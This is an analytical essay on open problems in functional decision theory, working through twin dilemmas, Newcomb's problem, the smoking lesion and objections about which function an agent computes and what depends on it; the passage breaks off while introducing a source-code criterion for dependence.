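# Open problems in functional decision theory: how to model agents and what the theory prescribes in particular cases

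## What is functional decision theory, and what does it leave to be filled in?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of what an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to do. Its main statement is *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). On this account, a rational agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, her decision function, which takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. She asks which output of this function would lead to the best outcome. For most choices, this gives the same answer as asking which act would be best. The answers can differ when something besides her own behaviour depends on the function's output, such as the behaviour of a copy of her, or of a predictor who forecasts her choice and acts on the forecast before she makes it.

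### Choosing alongside a twin

The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. An agent and her twin must each cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Dollars stand for utility here, so each additional dollar matters equally. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

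Defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating whatever the twin does, so an agent who holds the twin's choice fixed while comparing her own options will defect. Her twin reasons the same way, and they leave with $1,000 each. An FDT agent recognizes that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, and she decides how that reasoning should end. Since both will make the same choice, she gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting, so she cooperates. She does this for her own gain and doesn't assume that any signal passes between the rooms.

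The agent who defects is following causal decision theory (CDT), on which one should choose the act whose effects one expects to be best. On its traditional rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act one would most like to learn one had chosen. EDT also prescribes cooperation with the twin, since one's own cooperation is excellent evidence that she has cooperated too. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that FDT is not the first theory to prescribe cooperation in this dilemma, but they claim that FDT, unlike EDT, does so without treating every correlation as a reason to act.

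*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a blackmail case as its main argument against EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 in just two cases: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. Once she has it, paying is proof that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying has no effect on the termites. An owner disposed to pay has the same expected loss from termites as one disposed to refuse, but she also loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound, because that is when she gets the letter. FDT and CDT both prescribe refusal.

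An FDT agent therefore needs some way to distinguish her twin's choice, which she should treat as varying with her own, from the termites, which she should not. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, because both displays depend on the same sum, even though neither machine affects the other. In general, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidences don't count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris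 and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one were green.

A good predictor is in much the same position as the twin, though she has only a model of the agent's brain (a simulation, or perhaps just notes on scratch paper). If the model is accurate, its output matches the agent's decision. If it is imperfect, her prediction depends less strongly on that decision, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that some dependence remains.

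### Interventions and equation (4)

Turning this into a rule requires a way to compute what would differ if a decision function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. It uses a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a variable to one that depends on it. An intervention, written do(...), sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it along the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged.

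Intervening to set a variable to some value differs from learning that it has that value. Suppose someone can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If an observer learns that she took the $1, he may well infer that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. If he instead intervenes in his model to make her take the $1, this gives him no reason to infer such a stranger, and she ends up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100. EDT evaluates acts by the first kind of reasoning and CDT by the second. In Pearl's notation, a CDT agent with observation x picks the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where V is the utility of the outcome and E the expected value. She updates on what she has seen, then intervenes on the variable for her physical act.

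FDT keeps the machinery and moves the point of intervention. The rule that Yudkowsky and Soares number (4) is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here a ranges over the finite set of actions open to the agent, and V and E mean what they did before. P is a probability distribution over ordinary facts, such as the contents of boxes and the weather, and over the outputs of mathematical functions. For example, it includes a variable for 6288 + 1048, and should put most of that variable's probability on 7336. G is the dependence graph, which the agent uses to determine which variables change when a function's output changes, and x is what she has observed. The expression inside do(...) is the node she intervenes on, which represents the output of this procedure when run on the inputs P, G and x.

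FDT(P, G, x) thus appears on both sides, with a different meaning on each. On the left, it is the action that the calculation yields. Inside do(...), where the symbols are underlined to mark the difference, it is a variable in the agent's model that labels this output, and she can manipulate it without knowing its value. The self-reference looks circular but does no harm, because a program can contain an accurate description of itself, a standard result in the theory of computation (Kleene's second recursion theorem).

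A CDT agent and an FDT agent therefore differ in two ways. The CDT agent intervenes on his act, while the FDT agent intervenes on the function that produces her act. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action". The CDT agent also updates his probabilities on an observation, whereas in equation (4) the observation appears only in the name of the node the FDT agent intervenes on.

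### Newcomb's problem by the numbers

The reliable way to see what the change does is to work through an example with numbers, and the usual one is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A that contains $1,000 and an opaque box B. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has otherwise left B empty.

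In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from the function's node to her act and to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and the box together determine the payoff. One more variable, independent of everything the agent does, makes the predictor accurate with probability 0.99. The agent now carries out two interventions. Setting the function's output to "one box" makes her act one-boxing and gives box B a 99% chance of being full. Setting it to "two boxes" makes her take both and leaves box B a 1% chance. So:

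One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. A CDT agent's graph has no arrow from his act to the prediction, so his intervention leaves the chance of a full box at whatever he took it to be. Call that chance p. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. He takes both boxes for any value of p, and since the predictor can follow this argument as well as anyone, he usually walks away with $1,000. The EDT agent reaches the same figures as the FDT agent by conditioning on her act, provided that she isn't already certain what she will do. (The paper prints $999,000 for her one-boxing, which must be a slip, as the probabilities are the same.)

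With these payoffs, and a predictor equally reliable about both kinds of agent, one-boxing has the higher expected utility in equation (4) whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the accuracy could be far below 99% without changing the result. The result depends mainly on the arrow from the function to the prediction. Without that arrow, FDT gives the same answer as CDT.

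An FDT agent who has worked all this out is nearly certain to take one box, and so nearly certain that box B is full. One might object that she should then take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that her confidence is separate from her comparison of options. She believes the box is full because her function outputs "one box". To consider taking both, she must suppose that the function outputs "two boxes", and in her graph that changes the prediction too. This reply is consistent, but it depends on the graph. Someone who thinks the contents of the box should stay fixed under that supposition will reject the graph, and equation (4) gives no independent reason to accept it.

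### Where the theory came from

All the ingredients of functional decision theory existed before 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among the works containing similar ideas, and it is their source for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The more direct line begins with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a decision algorithm with source code S that receives an input X and must return an output. The algorithm works out what follows if S returns Y rather than Z on input X. If S returns Y, any program that calls S with that input will receive Y, as will any program that calls a different but logically equivalent subroutine. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S, so choosing an output amounts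 to choosing how that program runs.

Dai's proposal had no graph and no step at which the agent updates her probabilities. He used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" where Yudkowsky and Soares would later use the graph G. The subroutine somehow supplies beliefs about what depends on what, and Dai said it was a placeholder for an unsolved problem. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory, although the *Timeline of decision theory* notes that Dai's post doesn't use the name.

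Within a week of Dai's post, Yudkowsky published an outline of a theory he had been working on. In that outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he argued that a causal graph needs nodes for computations. Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to multiply 123 by 456, and someone knows the exact initial state of each. Under the usual rules for causal graphs, the two displays should then be uncorrelated. But if she learns that the one on Mars reads 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too. She was uncertain only about the product, so the graph needs a node for the product, with arrows to both displays. A decision can then have a node of the same kind. Yudkowsky developed this at book length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), but he put off formally stating the decision procedure because he wanted to add further steps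 to it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) took up both strands in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, in arguing that designing advanced AI safely requires better decision theory. The long paper with equation (4) and the conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* followed in 2017. In the conference version, Soares and Levinstein call FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. The peer-reviewed statement of FDT is the version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* published in the *Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

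### What the equation needs from outside

Equation (4) is a complete procedure once someone has specified a function, a graph, a prior and an observation. The puzzle in the worked example supplies all four, and readers can easily miss how much that settles.

The theory leaves open when two agents count as computing the same function. In the twin dilemma, both women reason identically by stipulation, and the analysis takes this to mean that they compute one function. But the node is FDT(P, G, x), and P contains everything the agent believes. Taken literally, this means that a twin who remembers a different breakfast runs the procedure on a different input, and equation (4) doesn't specify whether her output changes with the agent's. Newcomb's predictor is even less like the agent, since she may be working from a rough model that isn't an instance of FDT at all. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge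 that their theory needs a notion of similarity between algorithms and that nobody has a full account of one. Human beings also don't evaluate equation (4) in their heads, so for a person it's unclear even which function belongs in the node.

The graph is the largest thing FDT leaves to be filled in. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They didn't know how to define one, in part because all but one of the outputs an agent considers are impossible for her function. So they required the graph, G, as an input, just as CDT requires a causal graph. This isn't a problem in a philosophical puzzle, because the description specifies what depends on what, as Yudkowsky had remarked in 2009. Outside such puzzles, somebody has to decide what depends on what, and that decision can reverse FDT's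 advice.

Soares and Levinstein discuss a case from the philosopher Andy Egan in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. They find it "less clear" how to model whether being a psychopath depends on her decision function. They settle on an arrow from the function to psychopathy, on the ground that psychopaths just are people who would do such things, and with that arrow FDT prescribes not pressing the button. In a footnote they allow another reading, on which psychopathy partly controls what the agent does and her function cannot alter it. She would then weigh the button by her prior probability of being a psychopath, and press it if she thought that probability small enough. Both analyses use the same equation.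 Logic rules out some graphs, but neither of these two. For example, no arrow can run from a brain lesion into the node for FDT(P, G, x), because a function's output on a given input is fixed and no lesion can change it.

The prior P seems less of a problem in the worked example, because the intervention overrides the agent's initial opinion about what she will do. The rest of P, including the 99%, stays in the calculation. P must also assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that the agent hasn't worked out, a job Dai had given to his subroutine. And since the agent never updates P on x, it matters which beliefs P starts with, but Equation (4) doesn't specify how far back they should date.

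Finally, FDT could have been defined to treat the observation x differently. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B. A CDT agent updates on this and takes both boxes. An FDT agent switches to the node for "what my function outputs on seeing a full box" and still gives weight to the outcome in which box B is empty, because an output of "two boxes" would probably have led the predictor to leave it empty. She therefore takes only box B. In a footnote, "Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" prefers a version in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. It uses the simpler form only because the difference doesn't affect the dilemmas it discusses.

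In their conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares put two open questions ahead of the rest. The chief one is whether there is a method for inferring subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment, comparable to Pearl's method for causes. Earlier in the paper they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate an answer. It might not, because a scientist can test a drug by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others, but nobody can run a trial in which 6288 + 1048 has a different sum. The second question is how to define a fair problem, roughly one whose payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do in it and not on which theory she follows. They claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals on every fair problem they know of, but no one can test that claim systematically without a formal criterion of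 fairness. They also don't yet know whether FDT is optimal among decision theories, or how to define optimality formally.

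## Which mathematical function is an agent computing?

When Yudkowsky and Soares speak of an agent's decision function, they could mean a table of inputs and outputs, an algorithm, or a particular program. FDT's prescriptions can depend on which of these the node in equation (4) represents.

### Tables, algorithms and programs

Mathematicians usually treat a function as just a table, possibly infinite, that pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for producing the outputs, and very different algorithms can produce the same table. For example, one child might find 6288 + 1048 by adding columns and carrying, while another starts at 6288 and counts up 1048 times. A program is an algorithm written in a particular language. Renaming a variable gives a different program for the same algorithm.

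Suppose Ann and Beth face the twin dilemma. Ann works through equation (4), while Beth looks up her decisions in a booklet that lists an answer for every problem they could face. The booklet's answers all match the ones Ann would calculate, so the two women have the same table of inputs and outputs but use different algorithms. If the node stands for the table, setting its output changes what both of them do. Ann should then cooperate, because she gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If the node stands for Ann's algorithm, the booklet stays the same whatever that algorithm outputs, so she should defect and get $1,000 more.

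The right answer depends on how the booklet was written. If its author worked through equation (4) for each problem and copied down the results, the booklet depends on that calculation, and Ann should cooperate even though Beth calculates nothing. If the author tossed coins and the booklet agrees with Ann's function by chance, no output of her function would have changed the booklet, and she should defect. A more basic problem with the table reading is that Ann can't know that her table matches Beth's until she knows her own answer, which is what she is trying to work out.

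Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have in mind something between a table and an algorithm. Their two calculators can differ in design and still depend on the same sum, so a node covers more than one algorithm. But it doesn't cover everything that shows the right number, because a poster with "7336" on it would still show "7336" if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. In a footnote, they take no position on what computations are, and say that they describe both systems as implementing a function only to simplify the exposition.

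Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* represents a decision algorithm as a function that takes a decision situation and an option and returns a value for that option. This is finer than a table that maps situations to actions, since two procedures that always choose the same option count as different functions if one assigns double the values of the other. Kocurek notes that some purposes may require a still finer notion, on which different algorithms can have the same input-output pairs, but he sets it aside.

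Identifying an agent's function with her program is too fine-grained to link her to her twin, because the two would count as computing different functions if their code differed only in the name of one variable. The program is more useful for describing what an FDT agent holds fixed. *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* (2020) treats the agent's source code and decision rule as fixed throughout. She determines what her existing code will output by running it, rather than by imagining that she could rewrite it.

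### The two calculators

Even if everyone agreed to talk about algorithms, they would still have to identify which algorithm a given brain or machine is running. A calculator adds in the sense that we can read its physical states as numbers and, under that reading, it reliably goes from the numbers entered to their sum. For example, we can read certain key presses as 6288 and 1048, and the resulting pattern of lit segments as 7336. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that nothing in the machine determines which reading is correct.

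MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Given 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there, as it does here, the foreign machine works out the sum and then outputs its negative, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If the sign marks positive numbers there, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct. He thinks the same is true of a predictor who simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem. Under one interpretation, the simulation ran her algorithm, so she should take one box. Under another, it didn't, so she should take both.

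A commenter on MacAskill's post replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns either one's outputs into the other's. An agent whose simulation answers in French can still compare the case where she outputs "one-box" and it outputs "une boite" with the case where both answer "two-box" in their own languages.

This seems right about the calculators. Even if the foreign machine is computing the negative of the sum, it works out the sum first, so its display depends on the sum under both readings. Suppose that the predictor's simulation prints "two" whenever the agent would take one box, and that the predictor knows this and fills box B when she sees "two". The box is then full if the agent's function outputs one-boxing. This is true whether we call the simulation the same algorithm in odd notation or a different algorithm that reverses the answer at the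 end. MacAskill's example therefore shows that whether two algorithms are the same is partly a matter of interpretation, but it doesn't show that FDT's advice depends on that interpretation.

MacAskill's other case is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there are so many such mappings that many processes count as running many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to be isomorphic to the agent's decision function. Supposing that the function had a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different, which could matter far more than the contents of the boxes. Abram Demski, who works on this family of decision theories and commented on MacAskill's draft, agrees that a successful account must not have this result.

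The commenter suggests using whichever interpretation is relevant to the problem, just as one ignores the simulation's weight and power consumption. That works when the problem makes clear what is relevant. A stricter answer would allow only mappings that someone can fix in advance, for all inputs, and that are simple enough not to do the calculation themselves. The foreign calculator passes, because anyone who knows the sign convention can use it to find sums they haven't done. A mapping fails if it pairs next Tuesday's economy with "one box" only because its inventor already knew that the agent would take one box. This requirement would remove most of the spurious cases, but there is no agreed measure of simplicity, and an economy that reliably tracked the function by accident would still pass.

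Demski also argues that he needs facts about computation for reasons outside decision theory. He thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are going on in it, and anyone who agrees must accept that physical systems run some computations and not others. This argument will persuade only people who share that view of the mind, and they still need an account of which computations a system runs.

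He also suggests that the indeterminacy may be tolerable, since a Bayesian already treats the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective and could treat claims about what depends on her function the same way. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. The comparison seems weak in one respect, because evidence may not resolve disagreements about interpretation. Two people with different opinions about a coin will usually come to agree if they toss it repeatedly, but two people who interpret the foreign calculator differently may already agree about every display it will ever show. If such interpretations are subjective and affect the graph, two FDT agents with the same physical beliefs could get opposite advice without either making a mistake.

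### The input problem

Even if we specified the FDT procedure exactly, the node FDT(P, G, x) would represent only its output on one input, which includes the agent's beliefs and, through the variable V, her goals. Two agents who follow FDT but disagree about tomorrow's weather therefore correspond to different nodes, as do two who share all their beliefs but want different things.

This can prevent cooperation in the twin dilemma. Suppose Ann and Beth both follow FDT, but Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% and Beth puts it at 31%. If, because of this difference, nothing in Ann's graph links her node to Beth's, Ann's intervention doesn't change the probability that Beth cooperates, so Ann defects, just as a CDT agent would. Beth does the same, and they get $1,000 each.

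Informal statements of the theory avoid this by using a coarser description. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, has the agent choose the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". Soares and Levinstein describe agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm combined with credences and utilities, which separates the algorithm from the agent's beliefs and goals. Ann and Beth are then two instances of one algorithm. But that algorithm returns "cooperate" on some inputs and "take the train" on others, so there is no single output for Ann to set. She has to decide on which inputs she is supposing that it returns "cooperate".

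The obvious proposal is to discard whatever doesn't bear on the choice. Ann's node would then stand for the procedure's output on a short summary of her situation: the payoffs, the lack of communication and the fact that her opponent reasons as she does. This summary omits the rain, so it is the same as Beth's. The version of FDT that chooses policies does some of this automatically, because the observation x is no longer part of the node's name. If P dates from before breakfast, twins who ate different breakfasts still share a node, but twins who started with different beliefs or goals do not.

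Someone has to judge which details belong in the summary, and Ann can lose money if it includes too much or too little. Including the rain costs her $999,000. Suppose instead that Beth wrongly believes she is playing against a machine that always cooperates. FDT outputs "defect" on that input. If Ann's summary includes only the fact that two FDT agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, she will cooperate, expecting $1,000,000, and get nothing. She would have received $1,000 by defecting.

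So Ann can't just choose the description that gives her the highest expected payoff. She needs one that keeps whatever would change the procedure's output and drops everything else. To find it, she has to know roughly how the procedure behaves on inputs near her own before she has finished running it. She could instead keep the two nodes separate and draw an arrow between them, but she would need the same knowledge to justify the arrow. Outside a puzzle, whoever draws G has to make that judgement.

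### An agent unsure which function she runs

Yudkowsky and Soares work through one case in which an agent doesn't know which of two nodes is hers. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't observe whether she has the lesion.

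A lesion can't change what a function outputs on a given input, so in the model it affects her behaviour by determining her goals, and so which function she runs. With the lesion, she values smoking at $1,000, and her beliefs and goals together make up the distribution P<sub>S</sub>. Without it, she values smoking at −$1, and the distribution is P<sub>R</sub>. The graph has two function nodes, FDT(P<sub>S</sub>, G) and FDT(P<sub>R</sub>, G), with no observation to include. Her act follows the first if she has the lesion and the second if she doesn't.

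Take an agent who does have the lesion. She gives this a probability of p, and gives a probability of q to the hypothesis that FDT(P<sub>R</sub>, G) outputs "smoke". Her chance of survival is worth $10,000 with the lesion and $990,000 without it. When she intervenes on FDT(P<sub>S</sub>, G), she gets:

Smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refraining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

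Smoking is better by p × $1,000, which is $200 if p is 0.2. She counts only a fraction p of the pleasure because this function controls her body only if she has the lesion. Neither intervention changes p, since no arrow runs from the function to the lesion. An agent without the lesion does the same calculation with her own goals, expects to lose (1 − p) × $1 by smoking, and refrains. The correct value of q is therefore 0, though q cancels out of the comparison. Smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion among such agents, but FDT still prescribes it to everyone who enjoys it.

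This solution is odd because the agent is unsure which function she runs, yet she intervenes on the right node and scores the outcomes by the right goals without being aware of doing either. A computer program could do this, because it runs with the utility function it has. But to follow the advice, a person would have to know which function's output to imagine being different.

Kocurek points out that most agents can't tell by introspection which algorithm they use, and argues that their calculations should reflect this uncertainty. One way for an agent to do this is to suppose that whichever function she runs outputs "smoke" (the non-rigid reading of "my decision function") and to score each possibility by the goals she would have in it. The expected gain from smoking is then p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $1, which is positive whenever p is above 1 in 1,001. The result is the same for everyone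 with the same p, so on this approach people without the lesion should smoke too, whereas under the original model they should refrain.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that the problem is contrived, because it requires people not to know their own desires, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Another commenter on MacAskill's post objects that a procedure with a "disposition to smoke" isn't FDT. The model avoids this objection because its lesion affects only the agent's goals, so both candidate functions are instances of FDT. The model wouldn't cover a lesion that made the agent reason badly or moved her hand towards the cigarettes.

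### Errors, coin tosses and people who follow no theory

An agent can easily represent her occasional slips as a separate variable that affects her act but not her function, just as a cosmic ray may change a calculator's display without changing the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case where someone chooses between $1 and $100, and a cosmic ray has a tiny probability e of making her do the opposite of what she decided. If that happens, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An EDT agent who is almost sure that she will take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. For an FDT agent, the probability of being hit is the same whatever her function outputs. The expected value of outputting "$100" is higher by $99 × (1 − 2e), so she chooses the $100 if e is less than one half.

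Slips don't change the answer in Newcomb's problem either, if the predictor forecasts the function's output with 99% accuracy. If the agent does the opposite of what she decided with probability e, independently of the predictor's errors, deciding to take one box is worth $990,000 + e × $1,000 and deciding to take both is worth $11,000 − e × $1,000.

Regular mistakes are harder to classify. A calculator that always gives 54 for 7 × 8 can be described as a faulty multiplier or as a perfect implementation of a slightly different function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that well-functioning calculators agree insofar as they make no errors, but this assumes that one already knows what each calculator is supposed to compute. For a person with a habitual blind spot, the choice of description affects who counts as computing the same function as her. If the blind spot is part of her function, a twin who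 shares it runs the same function and a twin without it doesn't. If it is an error, both twins may be computing the same function as her, but only the twin without the blind spot computes it correctly.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a story about Death to examine agents who choose at random. Death perfectly predicts where the agent will be tomorrow and will collect her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo for $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. FDT prescribes staying, since Death will be wherever she goes. She might try to escape by choosing with a pseudorandom source, which produces random-looking numbers by a fixed calculation. She can't foresee the result, but Death can, so the calculation is in effect part of her decision function.

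A truly random coin is different because its outcome doesn't depend on any function. If she uses it to choose her city, she has an even chance of surviving and an even chance of paying for the journey. If the coin costs $1, this is worth $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499 more than staying. Equation (4) can represent this if "toss the coin" is among the available actions, with the way it lands as a separate variable. But pseudorandom sources bring back the input problem because they need a starting number, and two otherwise identical agents with different starting numbers are running the procedure on different inputs.

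None of this helps an agent who doesn't follow FDT. The node in equation (4) is the output of FDT, so if she decides by habit or by CDT, supposing that FDT outputs something else makes no difference to what she does. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz asks why an agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, a supposition that would make sense for anyone. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is certain she follows FDT.

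Real people are not much like ideal FDT agents. MacAskill says he runs none of the three theories and is glad of it, because his brain couldn't handle the calculations. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody could solve equation (4) with a realistic model of the world. They study the ideal case because they expect limited agents who approximate each theory to show similar strengths and weaknesses. But an agent who approximates FDT computes a different function, and two agents who use different shortcuts are guaranteed to give the same answers only on problems where both shortcuts work.

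Adopting FDT can also change which function someone runs. Suppose Ann and Beth have always made their choices in prisoner's dilemmas by the same habit, and Ann reads about FDT on her way to play one against Beth. Ann now works through equation (4), while Beth still decides by habit. If Beth's habit doesn't depend on the output of Ann's new procedure, FDT prescribes defecting. Ann then gets $1,001,000 if Beth cooperates and $1,000 if Beth defects.

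## When does something else in the world depend on the same function?

Even if Ann has settled which function she computes, she still has to work out what else would differ if that function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

### Why experiments don't settle it

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that a causal model needs a way to measure each variable and a way to intervene on it. Anyone with enough computing power can measure a decision function's output by running it. But nobody can intervene on the output, because the function always returns the same answer to the same input.

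Tampering with a device that computes the function does not show whether another device normally depends on the same function. If someone rewires one of two calculators so that it shows 7337 for 6288 + 1048, the other will still show 7336. We learn only that neither machine affects the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The calculators' displays depend on the same sums even though the machines have no common origin, so tracing their histories doesn't settle whether two machines depend on the same function.

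Observing how often things go together is not enough either. Soares and Levinstein discuss a case from the philosopher James Joyce in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. In her country, 20% of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% would shoot, and they always miss, which makes life in the country worse (a value of −30). Of those without it, 10% would shoot, and they always hit, which makes life better (a value of 10). Not shooting has a value of 0.

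In a group of 100 people, 16 shoot with the lesion and 8 shoot without it, so two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion. If the lesion doesn't depend on the agent's function, she should ignore that proportion and use the 20% base rate. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT prescribes it.

In a variant of the story, the lesion comes from a surgeon who simulates each citizen in advance. The surgeon gives the lesion to two thirds of those she expects to shoot and to one in 19 of the rest. The population counts are the same as before, but if the agent's function outputs "shoot", the agent now has a two-thirds chance of having the lesion, and shooting is worth about −16.7. FDT therefore prescribes holding fire. An agent who knew only the counts couldn't tell which graph to use.

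### The same function, or an accurate model of it

The official definition of subjunctive dependence requires both systems to compute the same function, which excludes near-copies. Soares and Levinstein want to include them. They describe the twin as running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and they think an agent's choices should still vary with those of a decent but imperfect approximation of her.

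Ann needs to know how Beth's choice in this particular problem would change if Ann's function gave a different output. Overall similarity between their algorithms is at best evidence about that, and it is hard to define similarity in a way that would settle the question. One could measure it by the share of problems on which two procedures give the same answer. A machine that always cooperates gives the same answer as an FDT agent in every twin dilemma, but it would cooperate even if her function output "defect". If someone copies the agent's program and adds a last step that swaps "cooperate" and "defect", the copy never agrees with her in this dilemma, yet its choice depends entirely on the function she computes. Comparing the code wouldn't help either, since the swap takes one line and a complete rewrite of the same method may have no lines in common with the original.

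Yudkowsky and Soares use a looser criterion for predictors, under which a predictor depends on the agent's function if it models that function accurately. Soares and Levinstein infer from the predictor's record of 99% accuracy that her algorithm must be very highly correlated with the agent's.

A predictor's accuracy does not seem enough to show that her prediction depends on the agent's decision function. Imagine a predictor who fills box B for everyone, in a town where 99% of people take one box. She has a 99% record without having modelled anybody, and an agent who knew this should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Even a predictor who is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers could be reading a gene that shapes people's tastes, and FDT would treat such a gene like the smoking lesion.

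MacAskill builds an objection on this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Newcomb's problem only requires a predictor who does slightly better than chance, and she could manage that without representing the agent's algorithm. She might know only the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how the agent acted in the past. Or she might have painted the transparent box green because that is the agent's favourite colour and he will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill concludes that FDT, on its most natural interpretation, prescribes two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. He reports Demski's suggestion that FDT's defenders could accept this, but answers that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

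His examples differ from one another more than he allows. Suppose the predictor who knows about past behaviour has watched the agent play 100 rounds, and fills box B if the agent took one box in more than half of them. If the agent made all those choices with the function he is using now, and his memories of earlier rounds don't affect its output, then that output determines the earlier choices as well as the present one. The graph has arrows from the function to each earlier act, and from those acts to the prediction. The agent should therefore take one box, even though the predictor has no model of how he thinks.

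If his function does distinguish between rounds, he can do even better. Over a long series, he could take only box B slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise. The predictor would keep filling box B, and he would average almost $1,000,500 a round.

When the predictor goes by nationality, what the agent should do depends largely on how the predictor learned the rule. Suppose the predictor surveyed 100 Scots, found that 60 of them took one box, and now fills the box for every Scot because a majority did. A Scottish agent's passport doesn't depend on her decision function, but the survey result might. If 20 of the 60 computed the same function as the agent, an output of "two boxes" would have left only 40 one-boxers, and her box would be empty, so she should take one box. If only 5 of them computed it, 55 one-boxers would have remained, and she should take both. MacAskill's description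 is consistent with either case.

### Choosing the source code

*Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* offers a criterion based on someone who can freely choose an agent's source code before sending the agent into the world. Under this criterion, a prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations this choice can't break. The predictor doesn't need to have a model.

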